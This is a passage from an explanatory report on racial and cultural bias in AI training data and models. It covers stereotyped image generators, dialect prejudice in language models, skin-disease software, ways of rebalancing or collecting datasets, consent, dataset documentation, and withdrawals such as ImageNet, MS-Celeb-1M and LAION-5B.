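The richest-looking group includes two Asian countries, so the results do not divide simply between Europe and everywhere else. Real differences in wealth could explain part of the gap, but the study did not compare the ratings with national incomes or housing conditions. This also makes it hard to judge the finding that 77% of the Nigerian car pictures showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of the American ones showed a paved road.

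The lack of variety is clearer evidence of stereotyping. The team asked the AI model questions about each picture, such as whether a house had a flat or sloping roof, and calculated how evenly the answers were spread:

$$D = \frac{e^{H}-1}{k-1}, \qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\ln p_i$$

Here k is the number of possible answers and p is the share of pictures with each answer. D is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. If 90% of the houses had sloping roofs and 10% had flat ones, D would be 0.38. D averaged 0.44 for the generated objects and 0.60 for GeoDE, a collection of real photographs that people in many countries took for researchers.

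Variety also fell slightly in newer models. The oldest, Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored 0.51 for variety in the appearance of objects, and version 3.5 scored 0.40. FLUX.1 made almost everything look new and expensive, which weakened the association with poverty but made the pictures very similar. A developer who checked only whether Nigerian houses looked poor could wrongly conclude that the model portrayed them fairly.

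The generators also leave out local customs or get them wrong. Rastogi and colleagues collected 26,139 failures from 524 participants in the student project described earlier, which produced the PLACES dataset. A prompt for vada pav, an Indian potato fritter in a bun, produced burgers and chips. A prompt for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a West African people) produced a white man operating on a sheep. Schools and homes looked poor even when the prompt implied wealth, and some models associated Pakistani and Kashmiri men with violence.

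Some failures favoured a majority within India over its minorities. The prompt "Gods worshipped in India" produced only Hindu images, and "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. Adding more Indian pictures would not correct this if they came from the same groups. Because participants were looking for failures, the dataset shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. The participants were students, so they may also have missed problems that older or less educated people would notice.

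Neither *GeoDiv* nor PLACES examined training data. English captions easily explain the sheep, because in them "ewe" nearly always means the animal. The poverty is harder to explain, because LAION's pictures of Indian cars, described earlier, were more varied than the generated ones. The stereotype probably comes from the data, and the model then repeats its most typical form.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

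Toxicity classifiers flag African American English too often, as described earlier, and dialect can also affect how a language model judges the speaker. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a version in standard American English that had the same meaning. They gave GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one version at a time and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race.

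For each possible answer x, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", they calculated how much more probable it became with the dialect, averaged over the n pairs of texts:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{dialect}_i)}{P(x\mid \text{standard}_i)}$$

The words that the models most strongly associated with African American English included "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy". If a model always gave "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after text in the dialect and 0.1% after standard English, q, the measure of association, would be ln 2, or 0.69. Some of the same models chose mostly favourable words when asked explicitly about African Americans.

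The language models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% for those who used standard English.

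Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and artificially altered standard English, and found that a general bias against informal or unusual text could not explain the effect. Their tests were still far from real use, where an employer's software would have a CV and a court would have evidence about the crime. The results show a prejudice that could affect decisions, but do not measure how often it does.

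Related experiments on other models and language varieties found similar prejudice. Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2024) had native speakers judge replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to ten varieties of English. The speakers more often rated replies to the nonstandard varieties as stereotyping or condescending. Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, repeated the approach with German. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that disadvantaged them. Naming the dialect increased the bias, whereas naming African Americans had reduced it. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the current size of the effect is uncertain.

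Confirmed cases outside the laboratory are also scarce. The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) reports that Belgium's equality body has received few complaints explicitly about algorithmic discrimination, although some involving AI and employment are beginning to appear. People who lose a job opportunity because of an automated decision rarely know which criteria it used, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people are affected.

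The evidence that this prejudice comes from training text is fairly strong, even though nobody has retrained these models on different text. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 showed the prejudice without any training on human preferences, so they must have learned it from their text. Later training on human preferences reduced openly racist answers in newer models but did not remove the judgements based on dialect. It is unclear which texts are responsible. Insults and imitations of the dialect are plausible sources, but so are ordinary novels and news reports in which only poor people or criminals speak it.

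### Diagnosing disease on dark skin

Datasets for skin-disease software are a clear example of missing data. David Wen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 public collections containing 106,950 skin-cancer images. Only 2,436 images had a recorded Fitzpatrick skin type. Of these, ten showed type V skin and one type VI, the darkest. The unlabelled images may include more dark skin, but developers who rely on these collections cannot tell.

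In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance*, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on diagnosis using 656 pictures from Stanford's clinics. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis, and the researchers matched patients with light and dark skin by age, sex and type of disease. They then tested how well three programs could tell malignant growths from benign ones. The table gives the probability that a program rated a random malignant case as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

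| Program | Light skin (types I–II) | Dark skin (types V–VI) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Classifier trained on HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three programs did worse on pictures of dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than chance. They also did much worse on the full set of pictures than in their developers' own tests, so skin colour does not fully explain their errors.

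Daneshjou and colleagues then trained models further on some of the new pictures and tested them on the rest. The gap between light and dark skin closed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data themselves. It also shows that the software could learn the task on dark skin. The pictures were few and all came from one institution, so the same repair might work less well in another hospital.

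Labels can also introduce bias. In the same study, dermatologists who diagnosed from the pictures alone were less accurate on dark skin. Developers who use such diagnoses as labels pass the doctors' mistakes on to the model, a problem they can avoid by using biopsy results instead.

Diagnostic software can also make doctors more accurate overall while widening the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 general practitioners to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from an AI program made both groups more accurate, but widened the gap among general practitioners. A hospital therefore has to test the doctors and the program together, because a program that is equally accurate on light and dark skin would not guarantee equal care.

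### Effects ranked by their link to training data

The ranking reflects how well the evidence isolates the data, and not how serious the harm is.

| Effect | Link to data | Best evidence for the link | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer diagnosis on dark skin | Strong | Further training on varied pictures closed the gap | Doctors' mistakes in labels, camera settings |
| More false matches for African and East Asian faces | Fairly strong | Some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, and changing the training mix changed the bias | Training goals, a single threshold, the database searched |
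| Wrong gender labels for darker-skinned women | Fairly strong | Errors fell after companies revised data and classifiers | Algorithm changes, tuning to the benchmark |
| Prejudice against African American English | Fairly strong | Models trained only on text showed it | Later training on human preferences |
| Stereotyped images of countries | Moderate | Skewed captions and ambiguous English words fit some errors | Models that repeat typical scenes, generator settings |
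| The "gorilla" label | Weak to moderate | Former employees described a shortage of Black faces | Poor contrast, choice of categories |
| Wrongful arrests | Weak | Known disparities in false matches | Searches without a threshold, unreliable line-ups, ignored evidence |

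## Repairing a dataset or building a new one

A builder who finds a racial bias in a dataset can delete material, change the weight given to each group, pay people for new pictures, generate artificial ones, or let the affected community control its own data. Few repairs work as well as one in dermatology, where adding a small number of pictures closed the gap in diagnosis between light and dark skin.

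| Option | What it can fix | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Insults and false labels | Lost data | Harmless material about the same group goes too |
| Resample | Unequal shares, links between groups and labels | Lost data | Unlabelled links remain |
| Reweight | The same faults | Reliance on a few examples | Errors in those examples count for more |
| Collect with consent | Missing people, places and objects | Money and time | The result is small, and payment attracts fraud |
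| Generate examples | Shortages | Computing, and real photographs to learn from | The generator repeats its own gaps |
| Hand over control | Decisions made by outsiders | Years of organising | Web scrapers ignore the licence |

### Deleting, resampling and reweighting

Deletion is easy and works well when the material has no legitimate use, like the slurs among ImageNet's categories. It works badly when a rule replaces judgement, as when C4's blocklist removed medical pages along with the pornography. Deletion also cannot add images that were never collected.

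Resampling keeps a random part of each larger group, so that all groups end up the same size. Suppose each photograph in a collection of 100,000 wedding photographs (again invented) shows one person.

| | Bride or groom | Guest | Waiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30,000 | 39,000 | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| Black | 6,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| South Asian | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

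The smallest group has 10,000 pictures, so the builder makes the three groups equal by keeping 30,000 pictures and discarding the other 70% of the collection. The share kept always equals the number of groups multiplied by the smallest group's share of the collection. If the builder also included a fourth group that made up 1% of the pictures, only 4% of the collection would remain.

The stereotype also persists, since about 30% of the remaining South Asian people are waiters, compared with 1.4% of the White people. To remove the link between group and role, the builder has to equalise the groups within each role, which leaves 1,000 brides and grooms, 6,000 guests and 1,000 waiters per group. This reduces the total to 24,000 people and removes 29,000 of the 30,000 White brides and grooms.

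Reweighting keeps every picture but makes some count for more during training. To give each group a third of the total influence, the builder divides one third by the group's share, which gives weights of 0.48 for White people, 1.67 for Black people and 3.33 for South Asian people. Statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

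Here it is about 55,000, so reweighting wastes less of the data than resampling does. But each South Asian picture now counts seven times as much as a White one, so any mistake in its label does too. These weights also don't change the share of each group shown as waiters, unless the builder calculates a separate weight for each group in each role.

Reweighting may also make no difference to a model large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) discuss this weakness in *CLIP the Bias*, but expect it to matter less for web-scale datasets, because the model sees each example only a few times. Both methods need a racial label for every person, and such labels contain errors.

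### Whether balance is enough

The best-known evidence that balancing a dataset is not enough concerns gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used pictures of people from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained a program to guess from the object labels alone whether a picture showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then trained a model to recognise the objects and made the same guess from its outputs.

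A model's mistakes should make gender harder to guess from its outputs, so Wang and colleagues added random mistakes to the annotators' labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model. If gender was still easier to guess from the model's outputs than from these altered labels, they counted the difference as amplification. They then removed pictures until each object appeared about equally often with men and women.

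| | Original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 |
| Gender guessed from annotators' labels | 67.7% | 53.2% |
| Gender guessed from the model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% |
| Amplification | 9.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Recognition score (out of 100) | 58.2 | 48.2 |

After balancing, the model's outputs revealed less about gender. But amplification did not fall, and losing 73% of the pictures lowered recognition performance by ten points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on unlabelled features of the pictures. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a model can link women to cooking even when equal numbers of men and women cook. The team got better results by training models to make gender harder to detect in their internal representations, which reduced amplification by 53 to 67% and accuracy by only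 about 1 to 2 points.

Face recognition experiments can directly test how the racial makeup of training data affects a model's accuracy. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) trained the same kind of model on 16 datasets and tested each model on pairs of faces from four groups. The table shows three of the results, using the datasets' own names for the groups. The spread is the standard deviation of the four accuracies.

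| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 1.25 million images | 94.9% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 95.5% | 1.13 |
| The same without African faces | 83.1% | 93.3% | 96.0% | 94.2% | 5.85 |
| 76% Caucasian, about 5 million images | 96.8% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 1.16 |

Leaving a group out of the training data more than tripled its error rate, so representation clearly matters. Yet the larger, heavily skewed dataset produced higher accuracy for every group than the balanced one, and accuracy varied across groups by almost the same amount. But the model made 1.9 times as many errors on Asian as on Caucasian faces after balanced training, and 3.7 times as many after training on the larger set. The larger set raised accuracy by about 2 points for both groups, which removed about two-thirds of the errors on Caucasian faces but only about a third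 of those on Asian faces.

Including equal numbers of faces from each racial group does not make accuracy equal, partly because the images differ in other ways. The balanced set's Asian faces scored lowest on an automatic measure of image quality, although Kolla and Savadamuthu warn that the measure may be biased.

A training set with unequal shares of each racial group may therefore give more equal accuracy than an evenly split one. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, compared 89 racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. A set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three groups gave more equal accuracy than an even split, with the same average of 75%. The most equal accuracy came from a set with 25% African faces, 75% Asian faces and no Caucasian or Indian faces.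 These models were far less accurate than Kolla and Savadamuthu's, so dataset builders should choose a mix by testing the model rather than copying these percentages.

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, argue that counting people is the wrong way to measure a dataset's balance, because some faces help a model recognise a group more than others do. They used a classifier to score how strongly each person resembled their labelled group, then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from whichever group had the lowest average score.

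Removing half of the 28,000 people this way cut the spread from 1.39 to 0.55, but accuracy fell for every group, and the average dropped from 94.8% to 91.8%. Removing an eighth was a better compromise. It cut the spread to 1.13, while average accuracy fell only to 94.7% and accuracy on African faces stayed at 93.4%.

Unfortunately, the method removes the people who look least typical of their category. Khan and Fu found that racial classifiers disagree about how to categorize Ethiopians and Filipinos, so this kind of balancing could remove people from these groups from the training data. A test set with the same four categories would probably not reveal the harm.

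The experiment also showed that reporting only the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates can make a worse model look fairer. When Neto and colleagues removed half of the people at random, that ratio improved from 1.99 to 1.62, even though the spread of error rates widened and every group did worse.

Researchers still treat a balanced set as a starting point. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trains on the same balanced collection and also changes the training method to reduce the remaining differences.

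### Balancing the data for CLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models to test the effects of balancing data at web scale. Their algorithm selects image-caption pairs so that men and women appear equally often and neither gender is associated with particular occupations. It kept 90% of the data, far more than in the wedding example, partly because it did not have to equalise several racial groups.

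Balancing the data reduced both the model's general tendency to assume a man or a woman and its links between gender and occupation, but timing affected the two differently. The general tendency depended on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The links to occupation changed gradually, in proportion to how long the model had trained on balanced data. A developer can therefore correct the general tendency by balancing only the data used at the end of training, but has to balance the data from the beginning to weaken occupational stereotypes.

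In a longer experiment with SigLIP, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed the model a picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, balancing the data cut the gap between the genders from 38.8 to 29.9 points on FairFace portraits, while accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%. Most of the bias remained, and they conclude that balancing is insufficient by itself. They did not test race, for which automatic labels are less reliable.

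### GeoDE and the value of new photographs

Collecting new pictures is the only one of these repairs that adds real information about missing people and places. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people through a data company to photograph 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, dustbins and front doors. The resulting 61,940 pictures are spread almost evenly over Africa, the Americas, Europe and three parts of Asia. The photographers gave permission for machine-learning use, and the pictures show no identifiable people.

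To measure the benefit, the team trained one classifier on 38,353 ImageNet pictures, then replaced 29,820 of them with GeoDE pictures and trained another. Average accuracy on GeoDE pictures not used in training rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. Accuracy on those from Africa rose from 62.7% to 86.7%, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 3.3.

Accuracy on European pictures also rose by 20 points, however, so much of the improvement came from learning how GeoDE's photographers take pictures. On Dollar Street, a stricter test, average accuracy for 13 kinds of object rose from 60% to 69%, though it fell for dustbins (from 76% to 68%) and stoves (from 89% to 85%).

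Each GeoDE picture cost $1.08, excluding the researchers' time. At that price, five billion pictures would cost $5.4 billion, which is too expensive for this method to replace LAION. But a few tens of thousands of pictures can still improve recognition of chosen objects.

Collecting new data also repeats old problems on a smaller scale. Most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, where the company already had workers. Too few people sent pictures of stoves until the team defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Read literally, that definition excludes the charcoal and wood stoves that many poorer households use.

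### FHIBE

Photographing people with their consent is harder. The most thorough attempt is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). FHIBE contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Africa supplied 44.7% of the pictures, Asia and Oceania 40.6%, and Europe 4.4%.

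Everyone pictured signed a consent form, which warned of risks such as deepfakes. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then deletes their pictures, looks for similar replacements and tells every user to delete the old version. Withdrawal cannot undo software or research already derived from the pictures. Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that.

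Participants reported their own age, pronouns, skin tone, hair type and ancestry, so annotators didn't have to guess. For ancestry, they could choose from 20 regions. Xiang and colleagues preferred ancestry to race because racial categories differ between countries. The dataset also records the camera, lighting, pose and surroundings, which lets a tester check whether an apparent racial gap has another cause.

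One such check examined why software for detecting people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier test set. For one widely used detector, the difference disappeared in pictures where most of the body was visible, so hidden limbs probably explained most of it. Another check traced face-matching programs' lower accuracy for women to women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could make the program handle changes of hair better without collecting more women's faces.

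In Xiang and colleagues' tests of face and body software, people with darker skin and African ancestry were more often among the worst-served groups, though the pattern varied by program. CLIP disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes gave "drug dealer" or "thief" when asked about a person's occupation. When asked what crime someone had committed, it gave more toxic answers about people of African or Asian ancestry. CLIP and BLIP-2 are older models, so these results do not describe the best systems of late 2026.

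Sony lets users train on FHIBE only to build tools that detect or reduce bias, and prohibits using its pictures to evaluate law-enforcement systems (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). A builder can therefore use FHIBE to find what to repair, but usually needs other data to repair it.

The dataset also has gaps. Participants had to pass a short English test, and the project excluded residents of mainland China and four American states. Only 0.3% of the pictures came from low-income countries.

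Sony paid about $308,500 for the pictures, and checking, legal work and a data platform added roughly $450,000. That comes to about $74 for each published picture, not counting the time of 25 staff. Sony had bought 28,703 pictures but dropped 5,855 for faulty consent or copyright forms and thousands more for poor quality.

It removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person pictured. Even after these checks, a search for 400 of the remaining people found 14 whose pictures were online. Xiang and colleagues suspect good pay, and higher fees for people who were hard to recruit, tempted some senders to submit strangers' photographs. Paying fairly therefore also requires a larger budget for checking.

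### Synthetic faces

Artificial faces can be generated in any racial mix, and they show invented people, who cannot object to their use. But the generator has to learn from real faces, and *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic datasets for face recognition, points out that many of those were scraped from the web without consent. Models trained on most synthetic sets did worse than models trained on real photographs for every group, and typically worst on African faces. Models trained on one synthetic set, VariFace, did better than those trained on a standard real collection, but its makers have not released it.

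Results since then are mixed. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a balanced synthetic dataset and describes the model trained on it as the fairest in its comparison. The model averaged 76.4% accuracy on five standard tests at an early stage of training. The fairness comparison uses a ratio of error rates, which can improve when a model gets worse. The standard tests are also 63 to 88% White, so average accuracy on them is a poor measure of performance on other groups.

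Artificial faces may be more useful as a supplement to real ones, although this can fail too. According to *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), software that detects fake videos can learn the quirks of one generator, so gains in fairness disappear on real footage. A builder who adds synthetic faces should test the resulting model on real photographs of the group they are meant to help.

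### Inclusion without consent

Pressure to diversify face data has led companies to take it from people without their knowledge. In January 2019, after *Gender Shades* had embarrassed it, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of almost a million photographs labelled with facial measurements, skin colour, and estimated age and gender. IBM said the set was meant to make face recognition fairer.

NBC News reported that March that the pictures came from Flickr and that IBM had not told the photographers or the people pictured. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but photographers had to identify them and IBM had not published a list. The pictures carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photograph under the photographer's copyright but do not show that the person pictured consented. Xiang and colleagues write that dataset builders commonly confuse a copyright licence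 with consent.

In October 2019, the New York Daily News reported on how face scans were collected for the face-unlock feature of Google's Pixel 4 phone. Google wanted more varied faces, and workers employed through the staffing firm Randstad offered people $5 gift cards for a scan. Several workers told the newspaper that their managers had sent them to find people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. They said they had been told to hurry people through the consent form and to describe the scan as a game. One worker said the instruction to approach homeless people came from Randstad when no Google manager was present. Google suspended the work and began an investigation, but defended the aim of making the feature work for people of every skin tone.

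That aim was reasonable, because a phone that fails to recognise its Black owner has a real fault. But the burden of fixing it fell on people who needed $5 and did not understand the scan. A count of the resulting dataset by race would have shown the improvement but not that burden.

### Whether better data helps surveillance

Some critics reject inclusion even with consent. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer and teacher Nabil Hassein argued that Black people have no reason to help perfect a technology that the police will use against them. On this view, a system that cannot recognise someone gives that person some protection. Xiang and colleagues raise a related concern about "hypervisibility", the excessive attention that some marginalised groups already receive.

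Defenders of better data reply that poor accuracy does not protect people, because the police use inaccurate systems anyway. Detroit's officers arrested Robert Williams after a false match. Many uses also have nothing to do with surveillance, and nobody gains from a program that misses skin cancer in Black patients.

The two sides are partly discussing different products. The objection has little force for medical software but is much stronger for police face recognition, because the same improvement that prevents a false arrest also makes it easier to identify everyone at a protest. Better data cannot settle whether the police should be able to do that. Sony's ban on law-enforcement uses of FHIBE is a partial answer, since it binds the people who download the dataset but not a police force that buys finished software from someone else.

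### Masakhane and Te Hiku Media

Community projects change who makes decisions about a dataset. Masakhane is a network of researchers and volunteers, mostly African, who have built language datasets and translation systems since 2019. Many contributors speak the languages they work on. For the MasakhaNER dataset, contributors marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten African languages. A later version covers 20.

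Their work has corrected a shortage of data and the assumption that English is a good default source for training. Developers who lack examples in a language often train a model on English examples and then apply it to that language. On the 20-language version, training on a better-suited language raised the average score by 14 points over training on English.

Masakhane generally shares its work openly, which helps African students and small companies, but MasakhaNER limits its data to non-commercial use. Fully open data would let any foreign company profit without giving anything back. The Nwulite Obodo licence, developed by African legal and language researchers, tries to keep the benefits of sharing while limiting this risk by giving users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones.

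Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps tighter control over the speech data it collects. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences, and in ten days about 2,500 people supplied some 300 hours of speech, which it used to build speech recognition for the language. Under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku acts as guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and grants access to projects that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people.

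This arrangement depends on trust that an outside company could not quickly gain, and on people to decide case by case who may use the data. It also makes independent checks harder, because outsiders need permission to test the recordings. Community members may disagree about who should give that permission.

Community control can produce a better dataset, but it cannot stop others from scraping the community's other recordings from the web. Te Hiku's licence covers only the data it holds. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on more than a thousand hours of web audio labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori people.

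### Gemini and corrections at the prompt

A developer can also leave the data alone and correct the output. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for a German soldier in 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for the founders of the United States produced similar errors. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

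He did not publish the mechanism. Software most likely added words about ethnicity or gender to requests before the image generator received them. OpenAI had introduced a similar correction for DALL·E 2 in 2022, and users exposed it by requesting images of a person holding a sign, which sometimes read "black" or "female".

Adding demographic details to a request works well for "an engineer". If the software changes it to "a South Asian woman who is an engineer", the image generator follows the added words instead of defaulting to white men. But the same change to "a German soldier in 1943" produces a historically inaccurate image, because a rule that applies to every request doesn't distinguish stereotypes from historical facts.

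Correcting the training data instead would not necessarily have prevented the error. A builder who equalised racial groups within every role, as in the wedding example, would also equalise them among German soldiers of 1943. Either method needs a suitable reference population for each subject, such as the people who do a job today or those who served in an army.

Changing the prompt is still attractive because it costs almost nothing, takes effect immediately, and works even when the training data is private. But it changes only what the added words mention. A generator that draws Nigerian homes as poor may still do so when the software adds a Nigerian engineer to the picture.

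## Documenting, withdrawing and regulating datasets

Repairing a dataset helps only the developers who know about the repair and switch to the new version. Someone who downloads a dataset usually sees only the files and a short description, and can rarely tell from these what the builder left out, who chose the labels or whether a newer version exists.

### What a builder should record

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that training datasets come with datasheets like those published for electronic components, which list each part's operating conditions, test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They advise builders to read all the questions before collecting data, while plans are still easy to change, and to answer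 them as the work proceeds.

The table shows part of a datasheet for the invented wedding dataset, with 100,000 photographs left after filtering and the same racial groups and roles as in the resampling example.

| Stage | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why does the dataset exist? | To train software that sorts wedding photographs for American customers |
| Composition | Is it a representative sample? | No. It holds half of the first 200,000 search results for the English word "wedding" |
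| Composition | Which groups does it identify, and how? | Perceived race, from a classifier checked against human labels on 2,000 pictures: 70% White, 20% Black, 10% South Asian. Waiters are 30% of the South Asian people and 1.4% of the White people |
| Collection | Did the people pictured consent? | No, and nobody notified them |
| Preprocessing | What did the builder remove? | Small files, captions in other languages, and pictures that a model rated as unlikely to show a wedding. The list of removed addresses is available |
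| Labelling | Who chose the labels? | Three annotators in Ohio for each picture, with the majority label kept |
| Uses | What is it unsuitable for? | Sorting Hindu or Chinese weddings, whose main ceremonies have no category, and guessing anyone's race or religion |
| Maintenance | How will users learn of changes? | By email to everyone who downloaded it |

The answer about preprocessing is the hardest to replace, because nobody can recover it from the published files. A fuller answer about race would also give the classifier's error rates.

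Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the stages of a dataset's lifecycle. The wording also discourages yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues oppose generating datasheets automatically, because answering the questions by hand is meant to make builders reconsider their choices.

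They also acknowledge that a dataset's builder cannot foresee every use and may have no demographic information about people whose pictures came from the web. A datasheet does not prove that its answers are true, and honest answers can create legal risk. The wedding company's admission that nobody consented would help a customer choose a dataset, but it would also help a lawyer suing the company.

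### How complete the documents are

The newest large survey, *CroissantMiner* (2026), looked for 30 items from Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning data, in 602 papers that introduce datasets. The average paper documented 19.2 of the 30 items, or 64%. More than 99% gave the dataset's name, description and creator, and more than 90% discussed its limitations. Fewer than a quarter stated when the data was collected or what was missing from it. These figures cover only research papers, and researchers generally document a dataset more carefully than people who upload one without a paper.

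Developers document datasets less thoroughly when they publish finished models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated component lists for about 98,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that only 39% of the lists contained any information about datasets. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that data cards, which are similar to datasheets but shorter, mostly cover technical details and contain much less information about privacy, law, ethics and limitations.

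The surveys disagree about limitations, probably because many conferences require authors to discuss them in papers, while nobody requires it on a data card. Even a completed field may contain little information. For example, "The data may reflect societal biases" counts as a documented limitation, although it would be true of almost any dataset.

### ImageNet's old versions

Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 published models and found that developers were slow to adopt a repaired dataset. Twenty of the models came out after the repaired ImageNet was released in 2021, and 19 of them still used a different version.

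| Version of ImageNet used | Models |
|---|---|
| Google's internal copy of the 2011 version | 32 |
| The 2011 version itself | 24 |
| Microsoft's internal copy | 6 |
| A reduced version made by outside researchers | 2 |
| The repaired version | 1 |

ImageNet's official site no longer offers the 2011 version, but Luccioni and Crawford found copies on other sites, including Academic Torrents. Google and Microsoft already had their own copies. Developers also keep the old version for a practical reason: they want to show that a new design beats earlier ones, and the comparison is clearest if all the models are trained on the same images.

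The survey covers one library of openly available models, and nobody outside the companies knows which versions commercial products use. Replacing a dataset also does not change the models already trained on it. Luccioni and Crawford recommend that hosting sites clearly mark which version of ImageNet they offer, which would at least stop people from downloading the old one by accident.

### MS-Celeb-1M

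In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million web pictures of nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft called them celebrities, but the artist and researcher Adam Harvey found journalists and critics of surveillance among them. Microsoft took the dataset offline in 2019, after Harvey and the *Financial Times* drew attention to it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), by Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or either of two other face and person datasets. It found that researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, often through cleaned or rearranged copies with other names.

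One of these derivatives is RFW, a standard test of racial bias in face recognition and one of the four datasets in which Khan and Fu compared racial labels. Its faces come from MS-Celeb-1M. Deleting every copy of those images would respect the people who never agreed to take part, but would also remove a tool for checking whether face recognition works worse for Black people. FHIBE, which Sony collected with consent, avoids this conflict for tests that do not involve police systems.

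### Why LAION withdrew LAION-5B

LAION took down its LAION-5B and LAION-400M datasets in December 2023 because LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION said that it had no tolerance for illegal content. Researchers had published evidence of racist and sexualised content in its datasets since 2021, but this had not led to a withdrawal.

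In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, and urged users of the original to switch. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, roughly one in 2.5 million, leaving about 5.5 billion pairs. The removal matters greatly for the children pictured, but it was too small to noticeably change the share of any racial group or the association between Middle Eastern people and crime words. LAION also offers a second version without most of the other sexual material, which may reduce the sexualised portrayal of Asian women and Latinas.

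Anyone who had already downloaded the images still had them after the dataset was withdrawn. Withdrawal also makes it harder for researchers to carry out new audits. A dataset's makers could keep a restricted copy for approved auditors, provided that it contained nothing illegal to possess.

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

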